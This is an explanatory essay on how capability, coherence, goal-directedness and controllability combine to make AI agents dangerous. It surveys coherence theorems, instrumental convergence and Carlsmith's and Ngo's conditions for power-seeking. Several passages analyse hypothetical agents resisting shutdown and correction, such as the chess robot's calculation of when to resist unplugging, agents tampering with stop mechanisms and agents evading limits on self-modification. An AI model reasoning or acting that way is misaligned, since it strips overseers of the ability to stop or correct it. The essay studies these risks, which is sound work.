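# Dangerous properties of AI agents: capability, coherence, goal-directedness and controllability

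## What the four properties are

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens next. A system that reads a firm's email, places orders and pays the invoices is clearly an agent, while a chatbot that only answers questions is barely one. Researchers who study the risks of such systems describe them by four properties: what the agent can do (capability), how consistent it is (coherence), how far its behaviour serves some goal (goal-directedness), and whether people can stop or correct it (controllability). They disagree about whether these properties appear together as AI improves, and much of the dispute over how dangerous advanced AI will be stems from this.

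The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's covers systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. A program that runs a fixed script unsupervised could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) requires more, including the ability to make plans to achieve goals. That is reasonable for its purposes, but it makes goals part of the definition when safety researchers still argue about whether a capable system must have them. The broad definition leaves that question open but also counts thermostats as agents. That may be a minor drawback. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) treats agency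 as a matter of degree, with a thermostat near the bottom of the scale, a chess engine higher up, and a human, who can choose and revise goals over decades, higher still.

### An office agent

Suppose a firm puts an agent in charge of office supplies. Every morning the agent sees a stock count, the remaining budget and any messages from staff. It can order something, ask the office manager a question, or wait. The manager has a stop button, which halts the agent until she restarts it.

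The standard mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (how many boxes of paper are on the shelf, how much money is left, whether the button is down), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the present state came about. Suppose the shelf holds two boxes, the office uses one a day, and the agent orders three more from a supplier who delivers overnight nine times in ten. Tomorrow the shelf will hold four boxes with probability 0.9 and one box with probability 0.1. In most real situations the agent sees only an imperfect signal of the true state, such as an unreliable stock count, and the process is then called "partially observable".

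A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action based on what it has observed. Levine writes it as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ of everything the agent has seen and done so far. A policy doesn't have to serve a purpose. "Order three boxes whenever the count falls below three" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every morning".

Reward and utility are easy to confuse. Reward belongs to the task or the training procedure. For example, an agent might get one point for each day on which nobody runs out of paper and lose a fifth of a point for each order. The sum of the rewards over the whole task is the return. A utility function describes the agent, and gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the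 average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a cheap supplier delivers on time with probability 0.8, and the agent assigns utility 10 to an on-time delivery from that supplier and 0 to a late one. The expected utility is 8, so a maximiser will choose this supplier over a dependable one with a certain utility of 7.

An agent trained on a reward won't necessarily act later as if it were maximising that reward. According to Levine, agents often don't, especially in environments unlike the one they were trained in. For example, an office agent that earned its reward in simulation by keeping shelves full may keep filling them in an office that no longer uses paper.

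### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can achieve at full effort. A test records only what the system did, which may be less. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. The office agent may be able to compare twenty suppliers and find the cheapest, yet on most mornings order from the first one on the list.

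A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. The two behave differently even as quantities, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the difference precise. For capability they use a formula from the statistics of exams,

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that (up to a scaling factor)

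$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u - \theta)\big),$$

and success is likely only while $\theta$ lies in a band between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, an even chance of \$30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of \$500. The even chance is worth most on average (\$15, against \$10 and \$5). A system too averse to risk takes the \$10, a reckless one takes the long shot, and both have all the arithmetic they need to do better.

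Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, preferring red over blue, and answering beyond their knowledge. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone. But these tendencies are mild, and the researchers induced the shifts themselves. The results are decent evidence that a test can separate capability from propensity, but they give much less evidence about how well the method would work on a tendency such as resisting shutdown.

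What an agent can do in practice also depends on the resources and opportunities around it, and on what people authorise it to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls these its affordances and permissions. For example, a company credit card is an affordance, and a rule that the agent must ask before spending more than \$200 limits its permissions. The same model with the same tendencies can do far more damage if it has the card and no such rule applies.

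### Goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour serves a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". On this account, a weak agent can be fully goal-directed. If the manager asks for the cheapest toner, an agent that can make only three price comparisons, and makes all three, is doing everything it can. An agent that could compare twenty suppliers but checks only two is much less goal-directed, although it may well find the better price.

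Not everyone defines goal-directedness this way, and formal measures differ in how far they separate it from skill. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that fails repeatedly may lack the ability rather than the goal.

Goal-directedness also depends on which goal is meant. Everitt and colleagues measure effort towards a goal that the user has set, while the worry about dangerous agents mostly concerns goals that nobody set. An office agent told to keep the shelves stocked within budget could score poorly because it very efficiently pursues some other end, such as spending the whole budget before the year closes. So a low score on the assigned goal is not reassuring by itself. Goals also vary in scope, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*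 (2025) grades agents separately on how complex their goals are and on how many kinds of work they can do. The office agent would rank low on both, even if it pursued its goal single-mindedly.

### Three things called coherence

Researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties, so a careless reader may mistake a result about one for a result about another.

Preference coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. The classical theorem here, which Levine sets out, comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms:

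- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: its preferences do not reverse abruptly when probabilities change very slightly.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves its preference between them unchanged.

Any such agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$, and $u$ is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem does not show that any actual agent satisfies the axioms. The usual reason for expecting agents to satisfy them is that an agent that violates them can lose money. Suppose the office agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay \$5 for each switch to a supplier it prefers. After three switches, it is back to its original contract and has spent \$15.

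One way to test for preference coherence is to ask a model to make many choices and fit a utility function to its answers. But as *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) notes, philosophers often object that such functions are too easy to construct to be good evidence of coherence. The paper instead tests whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. The researchers rewrote 100 statements at seven levels of desirability each and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often when the statement becomes more desirable. For example, an office agent that prefers a 10 per cent discount to free delivery should also prefer a 20 per cent discount to free delivery.

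Error-incoherence has nothing to do with rankings. It is the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next instead of repeating. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from a standard decomposition,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

and divide the variance by the total error, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They use several versions of the decomposition; with squared errors the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the right order is ten boxes of paper. An agent that orders fourteen every time has a bias of 4, hence an error of 16, no variance, and an error-incoherence of 0. One that orders six half the time and fourteen the other half is right on average. Its error is also 16, but all of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. Now replace both with a better model that orders nine or eleven at random. The error drops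 to 1 and the error-incoherence is still 1. Compared with the agent that always ordered fourteen, the new model is far more accurate and also far more incoherent in this sense, which is why a measurement of error-incoherence tells you little about how often a model goes wrong.

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as a sign that an agent consistently pursues the wrong objective, but a repeated mistake could also produce it. The agent that always orders fourteen boxes may have an aim that fourteen boxes serve, or it may be misreading a label.

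Goal persistence means keeping to the same goal over a long task, and failing to do so is called goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) gives early measurements of goal drift in language models trading in a simulated stock market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could keep to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length the researchers tested. All the models drifted somewhat when they faced competing objectives or had spent a long time on an intermediate goal. They were also more prone to drift by failing to sell shares that did not fit the goal than by making bad trades.

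Agents that drift from their goals may start doing things nobody asked for, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) observes that agents' inability to stick to a goal has also limited the risk from deceptive or manipulative ones. Whether a more persistent agent is desirable therefore depends on the goal it pursues.

A finding about one kind of coherence doesn't support conclusions about the others without an argument linking them. For example, an office agent might rank its suppliers consistently but mistype quantities at random. It might buy the same wrong toner every morning, and so show no error-incoherence, without having any goal that the wrong toner serves. Or it might keep switching from supplier A to B to C and back to A for a year while always pursuing the goal of keeping the shelves full.

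### Controllability

Controllability is the degree to which people can stop, redirect or constrain a running agent. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define it by listing what an authority can reliably do while the system runs. In the office, the manager can press the button to halt the agent, cancel an order it has decided on, tell it to buy recycled paper from now on, or forbid it to use a certain supplier, and each instruction holds. Li and colleagues also require the agent to remain useful when nobody is intervening. Without that requirement, a machine that never did anything would count as perfectly controllable.

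Alignment and corrigibility are related to controllability but distinct from it. Bengio and colleagues use "alignment" to mean creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. An aligned agent could still be hard to control. It might order exactly what the manager would have chosen for eleven months, then keep ordering after a stop signal in the twelfth because the shelves are nearly full. Corrigibility is an agent's own disposition to accept and assist correction, including shutdown, and theorists have tried to state formal conditions for it. A manager can control an agent that lacks this disposition with a stop button that cuts the power, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the wiring.

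Because of that last condition, controllability depends partly on the people and equipment around an agent. An agent is harder to control when its stop button is locked in a cupboard or the manager has stopped reading the order log.

### Why the combination matters

An office agent could have one of these properties and lack another. One agent might be able to negotiate contracts, write software and use the accounting system, but have no goal. Without instructions it sits idle, and with them it does a bit of one task and then a bit of another. A second agent returns every morning to the project of filling the building with paper, and nothing distracts it, but it does no harm because it can't complete the supplier's order form. A third agent has the same project and can complete the form, open credit accounts and hire a lorry. If it halts when the manager presses the stop button, the firm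 is left with a large delivery to send back. To cause serious trouble, this agent would also have to keep going after the manager presses the button, for instance because the stop signal travels through an email system that the agent itself administers.

An agent will therefore cause serious harm through its own aims only if it is capable of the harm, consistent enough to carry it through, headed in a harmful direction, and not successfully corrected. Official and academic accounts list similar conditions for "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, says this requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a deployment environment that gives the system the access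 and opportunity to do harm. Neither lists consistency separately. The report treats part of it, the ability to carry out long plans, as a capability, which is defensible but obscures a question on which researchers disagree.

A list of four conditions is more reassuring if the conditions are independent than if they tend to occur together. For illustration, if each had a one-in-ten chance of holding for some future system and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be one in ten thousand. If capability reliably brought the other three with it, the chance would be close to one in ten.

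The list covers only harm that comes from an agent's own aims. It leaves out misuse, where a person instructs an obedient agent to do damage, and malfunctions, such as an agent with no aims at all ordering a thousand times too much cleaning solvent. Stix and colleagues think such malfunctions might cause loss of control even if alignment were solved.

There are four main views about these properties. The first is that sufficiently capable agents tend to become consistent maximisers of some utility function, because training and competition remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. The second is that danger requires several conditions at once, so one must assess each of them and can intervene on any. The third, which Hägele and colleagues have done much to test, is that capability can grow without coherence or stable goals, and that the failures of advanced systems will look more like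 industrial accidents than plots. The fourth, held by Li and colleagues, is that training an agent to behave well, however successfully, does not make it stoppable, and that engineers have to design controllability in. A person could hold more than one of these views, but they differ on some fairly specific questions: whether capability leads to goals, and whether goals lead to power-seeking; whether anyone can measure goal-directedness separately from capability; whether models become more coherent as they become more capable; how much of the current margin of safety depends on what models cannot yet do; and whether more capable agents are harder to control.

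## The view that capable agents become consistent maximisers

On the first of the four views, an agent that becomes capable enough will also become consistent, pursue some goal persistently and resist people who try to stop it, even if its builders wanted none of this. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out much of the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, have developed the view further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of what an agent with a goal would do.

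This literature contains two main arguments that capability leads to goals. One relies on theorems about consistent choice, and the other on what an agent needs to finish a long task. They are worth assessing separately because evidence against one may not weaken the other.

### What inconsistency costs

The office agent that paid \$5 for each switch as it cycled through three suppliers is an example of what philosophers call a money pump. Nothing in the agent's preferences gives it a reason to stop after one round, so it would keep paying until its budget ran out.

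In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates the loss from circular preferences with a single payment. A diner with circular tastes in pizza pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps, to onion and back to mushroom. The diner has followed a "dominated strategy", meaning that another available strategy does strictly better (in this case, keeping the slice and the penny). Circular preferences can cause a loss even without a swindler. In Omohundro's example, from a 2008 conference talk that he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis wastes time and energy driving in circles.

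A less obvious pump works on agents that violate independence. Yudkowsky adapts it from the Allais paradox, a well-known finding in psychology. Most people prefer \$1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of \$5 million to a 50 per cent chance of \$1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires

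$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}),$$

and the second requires $0.45\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.5\,u(\$1\text{m})$, which on doubling both sides is the reverse of the first.

Yudkowsky shows how someone could make money from this by imagining a switch with two settings. Setting A gives a certain \$1 million, and setting B gives a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million. The switch starts at A, and in a minute a coin toss will decide whether the player gets to play. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50 per cent chance of \$1 million and a 45 per cent chance of \$5 million, prefers the second, and pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the player wins the toss, the choice is between a certain \$1 million and a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million. The player now prefers the certain million and pays a second cent to move the switch back to A.

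An agent can avoid such losses without thinking in numbers. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends \$600,000 to save one patient and turns down a chance to save another for \$400,000. Choosing the second patient instead would have saved as many lives and left \$200,000 to save more. Once no such improvement remains, he behaves as if he had put a single price on a life (setting aside options too large for his budget), even if he finds that idea offensive and only moved money around until he could do no better.

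### What the theorem proves

The general result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Of its four axioms, the proof leans most on continuity and independence, which are easier to use in symbols. Write $L \succeq M$ when an agent considers lottery $L$ at least as good as lottery $M$, and $L \sim M$ when it is indifferent between them. Then:

- Continuity: if $L \succeq M \succeq N$, some probability $p$ makes $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$.
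- Independence: for any $N$ and any $p$ above 0, $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$.

An agent that also satisfies completeness and transitivity has a utility function $u$ on outcomes $\omega$ such that, as Levine states it for a finite set of outcomes,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

The proof shows how to find $u$. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. That $p$ is the outcome's utility. If the office agent is indifferent between a delivery on Tuesday and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of delivery on Monday and a 0.3 chance of none at all, Tuesday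 has utility 0.7. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Each lottery reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability.

The theorem does not specify what the utility function favours, and it gives no reason to obey the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide those reasons, but they support some axioms better than others. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an "almost" money pump for continuity.

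Yudkowsky relies less on this one theorem than on the number of results that support the same conclusion. He gives most weight to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which is roughly that any rule for acting on observations either is equivalent to updating probabilities by Bayes' rule from some starting point or does strictly worse than a rule that is. He concedes that his own arguments are intuitive and not proofs. Elliott Thornley disputes the whole line of argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

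### From exploitable agents to capable ones

Even if inconsistent agents lose money, it does not follow that capable agents will be consistent. Omohundro offers two mechanisms that could make them so, the first of which is outside pressure. In a market, rivals have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and take its money. In nature, competing species exploit inconsistent behaviour in much the same way, and natural selection tends to remove it. Levine adds that competition may therefore favour agents that are well modelled as maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

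Omohundro's second mechanism, self-improvement, is not limited to weaknesses that rivals have found. An AI that can examine and change its own design has reason to look for all its weaknesses and to remove those it can fix without using too many resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" among systems that improve themselves. He also expects such an AI to write its goals down as an explicit utility function, so that the changes its later versions make will serve its present goals. This is a much stronger claim than that the AI will become consistent, and *AI prediction case study 5* identifies it as a key assumption of Omohundro's argument.

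Yudkowsky's version doesn't involve self-modification. Suppose a machine is far better than people at achieving its goals. If we could see it spending resources only to end up where it started, we could name a better strategy, so it would be less capable than we had supposed. It may still waste effort in ways people cannot detect, because perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But to us it would look, at least approximately, like an expected-utility maximiser. This conclusion is easier to defend than Omohundro's because it is more modest, concerning how the machine appears from outside.

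This is probably the weakest step in the argument. The pressure towards coherence may be slight if nobody is around to exploit the agent. Bostrom makes the related point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with incoherent probabilities loses little if it expects no bookmakers who could exploit this or has a policy of not betting, and it saves the effort of making its beliefs coherent. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes, the pressure acts only on agents that have preferences their choices could thwart. One can also contrive a utility function to fit any behaviour. The step implies that more capable models should have more orderly preferences than weaker ones. If they turned out not to, its defenders would have to explain why the pressure had not worked.

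### From goals to resisting correction

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, because some things are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom pairs it with the "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If he is right, we cannot assume that a very intelligent agent will have humane goals, but we can still predict some of the means it will pursue. His argument requires the agent to have foresight and a goal, but he does not derive it from the coherence theorems, so it could hold even if they fail.

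Omohundro calls these shared tendencies "drives", by which he means that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. He says that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, even though people with all sorts of aims have good reason to do so.

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function counts only the games of chess it wins against good players. It would play better with more computing power and with money for books and tutors, so it has reason to acquire both, and nothing in its utility function favours doing so honestly. It also has reason to improve its search algorithms as early as possible, because an improvement takes effort once and benefits it from then on. Copies of itself could play more games and keep the project going if one machine broke.

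It also has reason to stay switched on, and some invented numbers show how little encouragement it needs. Suppose the robot expects to win 10 more games if its owner unplugs it tonight, and 10,000 if it keeps running for years. Trying to prevent the unplugging would use up time in which it could have won 5 games. If its chance of success is $p$, resisting raises its expected number of wins whenever

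$$9{,}990\,p > 5,$$

which holds for any chance above about one in 2,000. The owner's wishes do not appear in the calculation because nobody put them in the utility function.

The same reasoning applies to correction. If the owner wants to change the robot's goal to include draughts, the robot has a reason to resist, because it judges the change by its present goal and would play less chess afterwards. Bostrom considers preserving final goals more fundamental than survival for software agents. An agent that can copy itself loses little when one copy shuts down if another with the same goals carries on, but it has nothing to gain from surviving as an agent with different goals. On this account, an expected-utility maximiser is not corrigible by default, and it becomes harder to correct as it gets better at planning.

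Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-modification would work for long. He argues that a system denied access to its own code will treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and that a system given an aversion to modifying itself may build a second system to do the work.

Both men allow exceptions. An agent might choose to change its final goals. It might adopt a new one so that others can trust its promises, or delete part of a utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. Omohundro says a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. The drives themselves also have exceptions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro notes that they do not apply to "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation covers only goals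 that extend some way into the future, and he accepts that an agent without easy ways to gather and use resources may not find them worth pursuing.

A modest goal is less of a safeguard than it seems. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be quite certain that it counted correctly, so if it has nothing better to do and acquiring resources has no downside for it, it will keep acquiring them to check again. This depends on the agent being a maximiser, since an agent that needed to be only 99 per cent sure would stop once it reached that level.

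Capable agents might have goals and still not resist human control. Their goals might be short-term, include deference to people, or require only a good enough result. Later theorists have tried to prove which goals and environments make power useful. The behaviour of actual agents is harder to interpret, because Bostrom's theory also predicts that an agent will cooperate as long as cooperation serves its goal. An office agent's obedience is therefore weak evidence against the theory if the agent has never had a realistic chance to serve its goal better by disobeying.

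### Wanting things and long tasks

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, reaches a similar conclusion without using utility functions. He was responding to people who thought language models' apparent lack of desires counted against the older predictions. In his view, the models' lack of desires and their poor performance on long, novel tasks were more or less the same fact.

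Suppose the manager asks the office agent to move the firm to a new building within eight months. The landlord pulls out, then the removal company goes bankrupt, then the new lift turns out to be too small for the desks. Nobody could have scripted all this in advance. An agent that changed its goal after each setback would never finish the move, so one that does finish must have kept working towards the same goal from each new situation.

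Soares calls this wanting something "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. This kind of wanting comes in degrees. It resembles what the measures of goal persistence are meant to capture, except that Soares cares most about whether the agent recovers from surprises.

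He then adds, with less argument, that the agent's goal need not be the one its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good food, warmth and the admiration of friends. These wants served reproduction well enough until people invented birth control. An agent could likewise learn to pursue a mix of things that were correlated with success in training. If people noticed this and tried to shut the agent down, they would be an obstacle to its goals, and it would already be very good at getting around obstacles.

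Yudkowsky and Soares put the point less absolutely in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They accept that an AI without much persistence might cure Alzheimer's disease if a simple drug happens to work. They think curing cancer would more likely require an AI that plans, runs its own experiments and keeps going, and that curing ageing almost certainly would. Companies competing to solve such problems would select for drive, whether or not they meant to.

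The first part of this argument is hard to deny, perhaps because, as Soares admits, it is close to a tautology. Evidence could count against the later parts. People might complete long tasks by dividing them into short ones and checking each result, so that no single system pursues a target for long. An agent might also pursue an assigned target persistently and still accept a stop signal. A critical review posted beneath the essay makes this second point by comparison with humans, who can want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and sometimes put integrity first. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best AI systems could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about sixteen hours, so the argument can now be tested. If Soares is right, these systems should behave more as if they want things than the models of 2023 did.

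People who hold this view draw different practical conclusions from it. Soares would rather nobody built such agents until people know how to give them the right targets. Omohundro has seen no evidence that aligning an AI's goals with human values is extremely hard, though he warns that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form. He wants engineers to keep building autonomous systems, but to give them cooperative goals and have them governed by laws and enforcement like those that keep most human sociopaths from doing harm.

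## The view that danger needs several conditions at once

On the second view, an agent would try to take power from people only if it had several traits more specific than rationality, and researchers can check for each trait separately. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, give the fullest lists of these traits.

Neither Ngo nor Carlsmith builds on the coherence theorems. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo objects that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can learn little from the theorems about what a powerful AI would do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith also tries to avoid relying on utility functions. His test is whether we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it makes plans. A system can pass this test even if its goals are complicated or change from one situation to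 the next.

### Ngo's six traits

Ngo accepts that power is useful for many goals. But this gives an agent a reason to seek power only if its goals are large enough to benefit, and the agent must also follow the reasoning when it leads somewhere extreme. He breaks this kind of agency down into six traits:

- Self-awareness: the agent understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A physics model trained on impersonal data might predict a great deal without representing itself or its outputs at all.
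- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones. An agent without this trait might consider only plans of one type, such as solving one subproblem and then the next.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. An office agent that lacked this might refuse to lie to a supplier even if the lie would get the paper delivered sooner.
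- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future. Without this, the office agent would care about this week's shelves and ignore a scheme that paid off in ten years.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best. People fall short of this when they are torn between two desires, and a group of AIs would fall short if its members had different goals.
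- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change. An agent without this trait might repeat a routine that had stopped working, or carry out a plan that other systems had made without being able to rethink it.

All six come in degrees, and Ngo does not claim the list is complete. A calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator has a little consequentialism because it routes drivers around traffic jams. Ngo's term "coherence" is closest to goal persistence, but it also covers conflicts between parts of a system at a single moment.

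Scale is hard to judge because it depends on how the agent thinks about its goal. In a reply to a reader, Ngo imagines someone who wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting one by 1 per cent by ordering ten. Most people wouldn't do this, partly to save money, but also because they are thinking about getting a coffee, not about maximising the probability of having one. Ngo sees no reason why an AI couldn't think about all its goals this way. Such an AI would not behave like Bostrom's agent, which keeps acquiring resources to recount its 32 paperclips.

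An agent with all six traits could still be safe. If its goal were to remain subordinate to people, it might never seek influence. The traits are also not strictly necessary, since an AI that valued power for its own sake could seek it without having many of them.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith's 2021 report is about systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried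 to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses the related idea of situational awareness, which is narrower and probably easier to test. A system is situationally aware if it knows that it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use.

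Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* replaces these properties with a longer list, in which agentic planning becomes three conditions. The agent must be able to search over plans and choose between them. Planning must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand. For example, a language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. Finally, the agent needs "adequate execution coherence", meaning it carries out its plan instead of abandoning it halfway, as people often do with a resolution to go to the gym every day.

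Strategic awareness becomes the condition that the agent considers a "rogue option", a plan to gain or keep power in ways nobody intended. An agent could understand how to embezzle from its employer without ever considering it. Carlsmith is less worried about an agent that never considers such a plan if it would have rejected the plan anyway. If it would have adopted the plan, people are relying on a very intelligent system to keep making the mistake of not considering it.

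The agent's motivation must also meet two conditions. Some part of the agent must care about outcomes in the world, and it must care about them over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find extra computers useful but have no time to hack into them.

The final condition is that going rogue must be the agent's best option, all things considered. Carlsmith admits that his earlier work was too vague about this. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with \$10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Let $A$ be the value to her of the money on those terms, $F$ how bad it would be to fail, $I$ how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved, and $S$ the value of carrying on in her job. Carlsmith doesn't assume that agents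 maximise expected utility, but if she did, she would steal when

$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S,$$

where $p$ is her chance of success. With invented values of 100 for $A$, 60 for $F$, 20 for $I$ and 40 for $S$, she would steal only if $p$ were above 0.75. At even odds she stays honest.

Omohundro's chess robot would resist even with a much lower chance of success, because it had almost nothing to lose by failing, no dislike of the means and little to look forward to if it cooperated. Instrumental convergence shows only that $A$ is positive for many agents, and whether they resist also depends on the other terms in the inequality. Carlsmith thinks earlier writers neglected those terms because they imagined an AI that could take over the world easily and by many different routes. For such an AI, $p$ is close to 1, so it hardly matters how bad failure would be, and the AI can probably find a route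 that involves little it dislikes. He finds this "disturbingly plausible" if capabilities rise very fast, but far from certain, since other AIs almost as strong would already exist. Advanced capability still matters in the newer list, mainly because it raises the chance of success.

The inequality also shows where people could intervene. Better monitoring lowers $p$, and training might raise $I$. Carlsmith calls changing what an agent can do "option control" and changing what it wants "motivation control". Societies use both against crime, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that stealing is wrong.

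### Why it matters whether the conditions arrive together

When four conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 6 per cent ($0.5^4$) if they are independent, and 50 per cent if they always occur together.

The truth could well lie in between. Imagine that a single cause, such as strong demand for AI that can manage long projects, has an even chance of being present. If it is present, each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and if it is absent, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all four is

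$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^4) \approx 0.33.$$

We can reach the same figure by multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions, but only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The first condition has a 50 per cent chance. If it holds, the common cause is probably present, so the second has an 82 per cent chance. The third then has an 89 per cent chance, and the fourth has a 90 per cent chance.

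Carlsmith gives most weight to commercial demand as the mechanism linking the conditions. A company that wants an AI to help it grow over the next five years is asking for planning, follow-through and concern for outcomes together. Training could also link the conditions. Ngo argues that complex environments full of competitors reward agents for looking further ahead and adapting their plans, and Carlsmith notes that training on internet text does little to limit what a system knows about its strategic situation. Planning might appear even when nobody wants it, because it helps with another task, such as predicting text.

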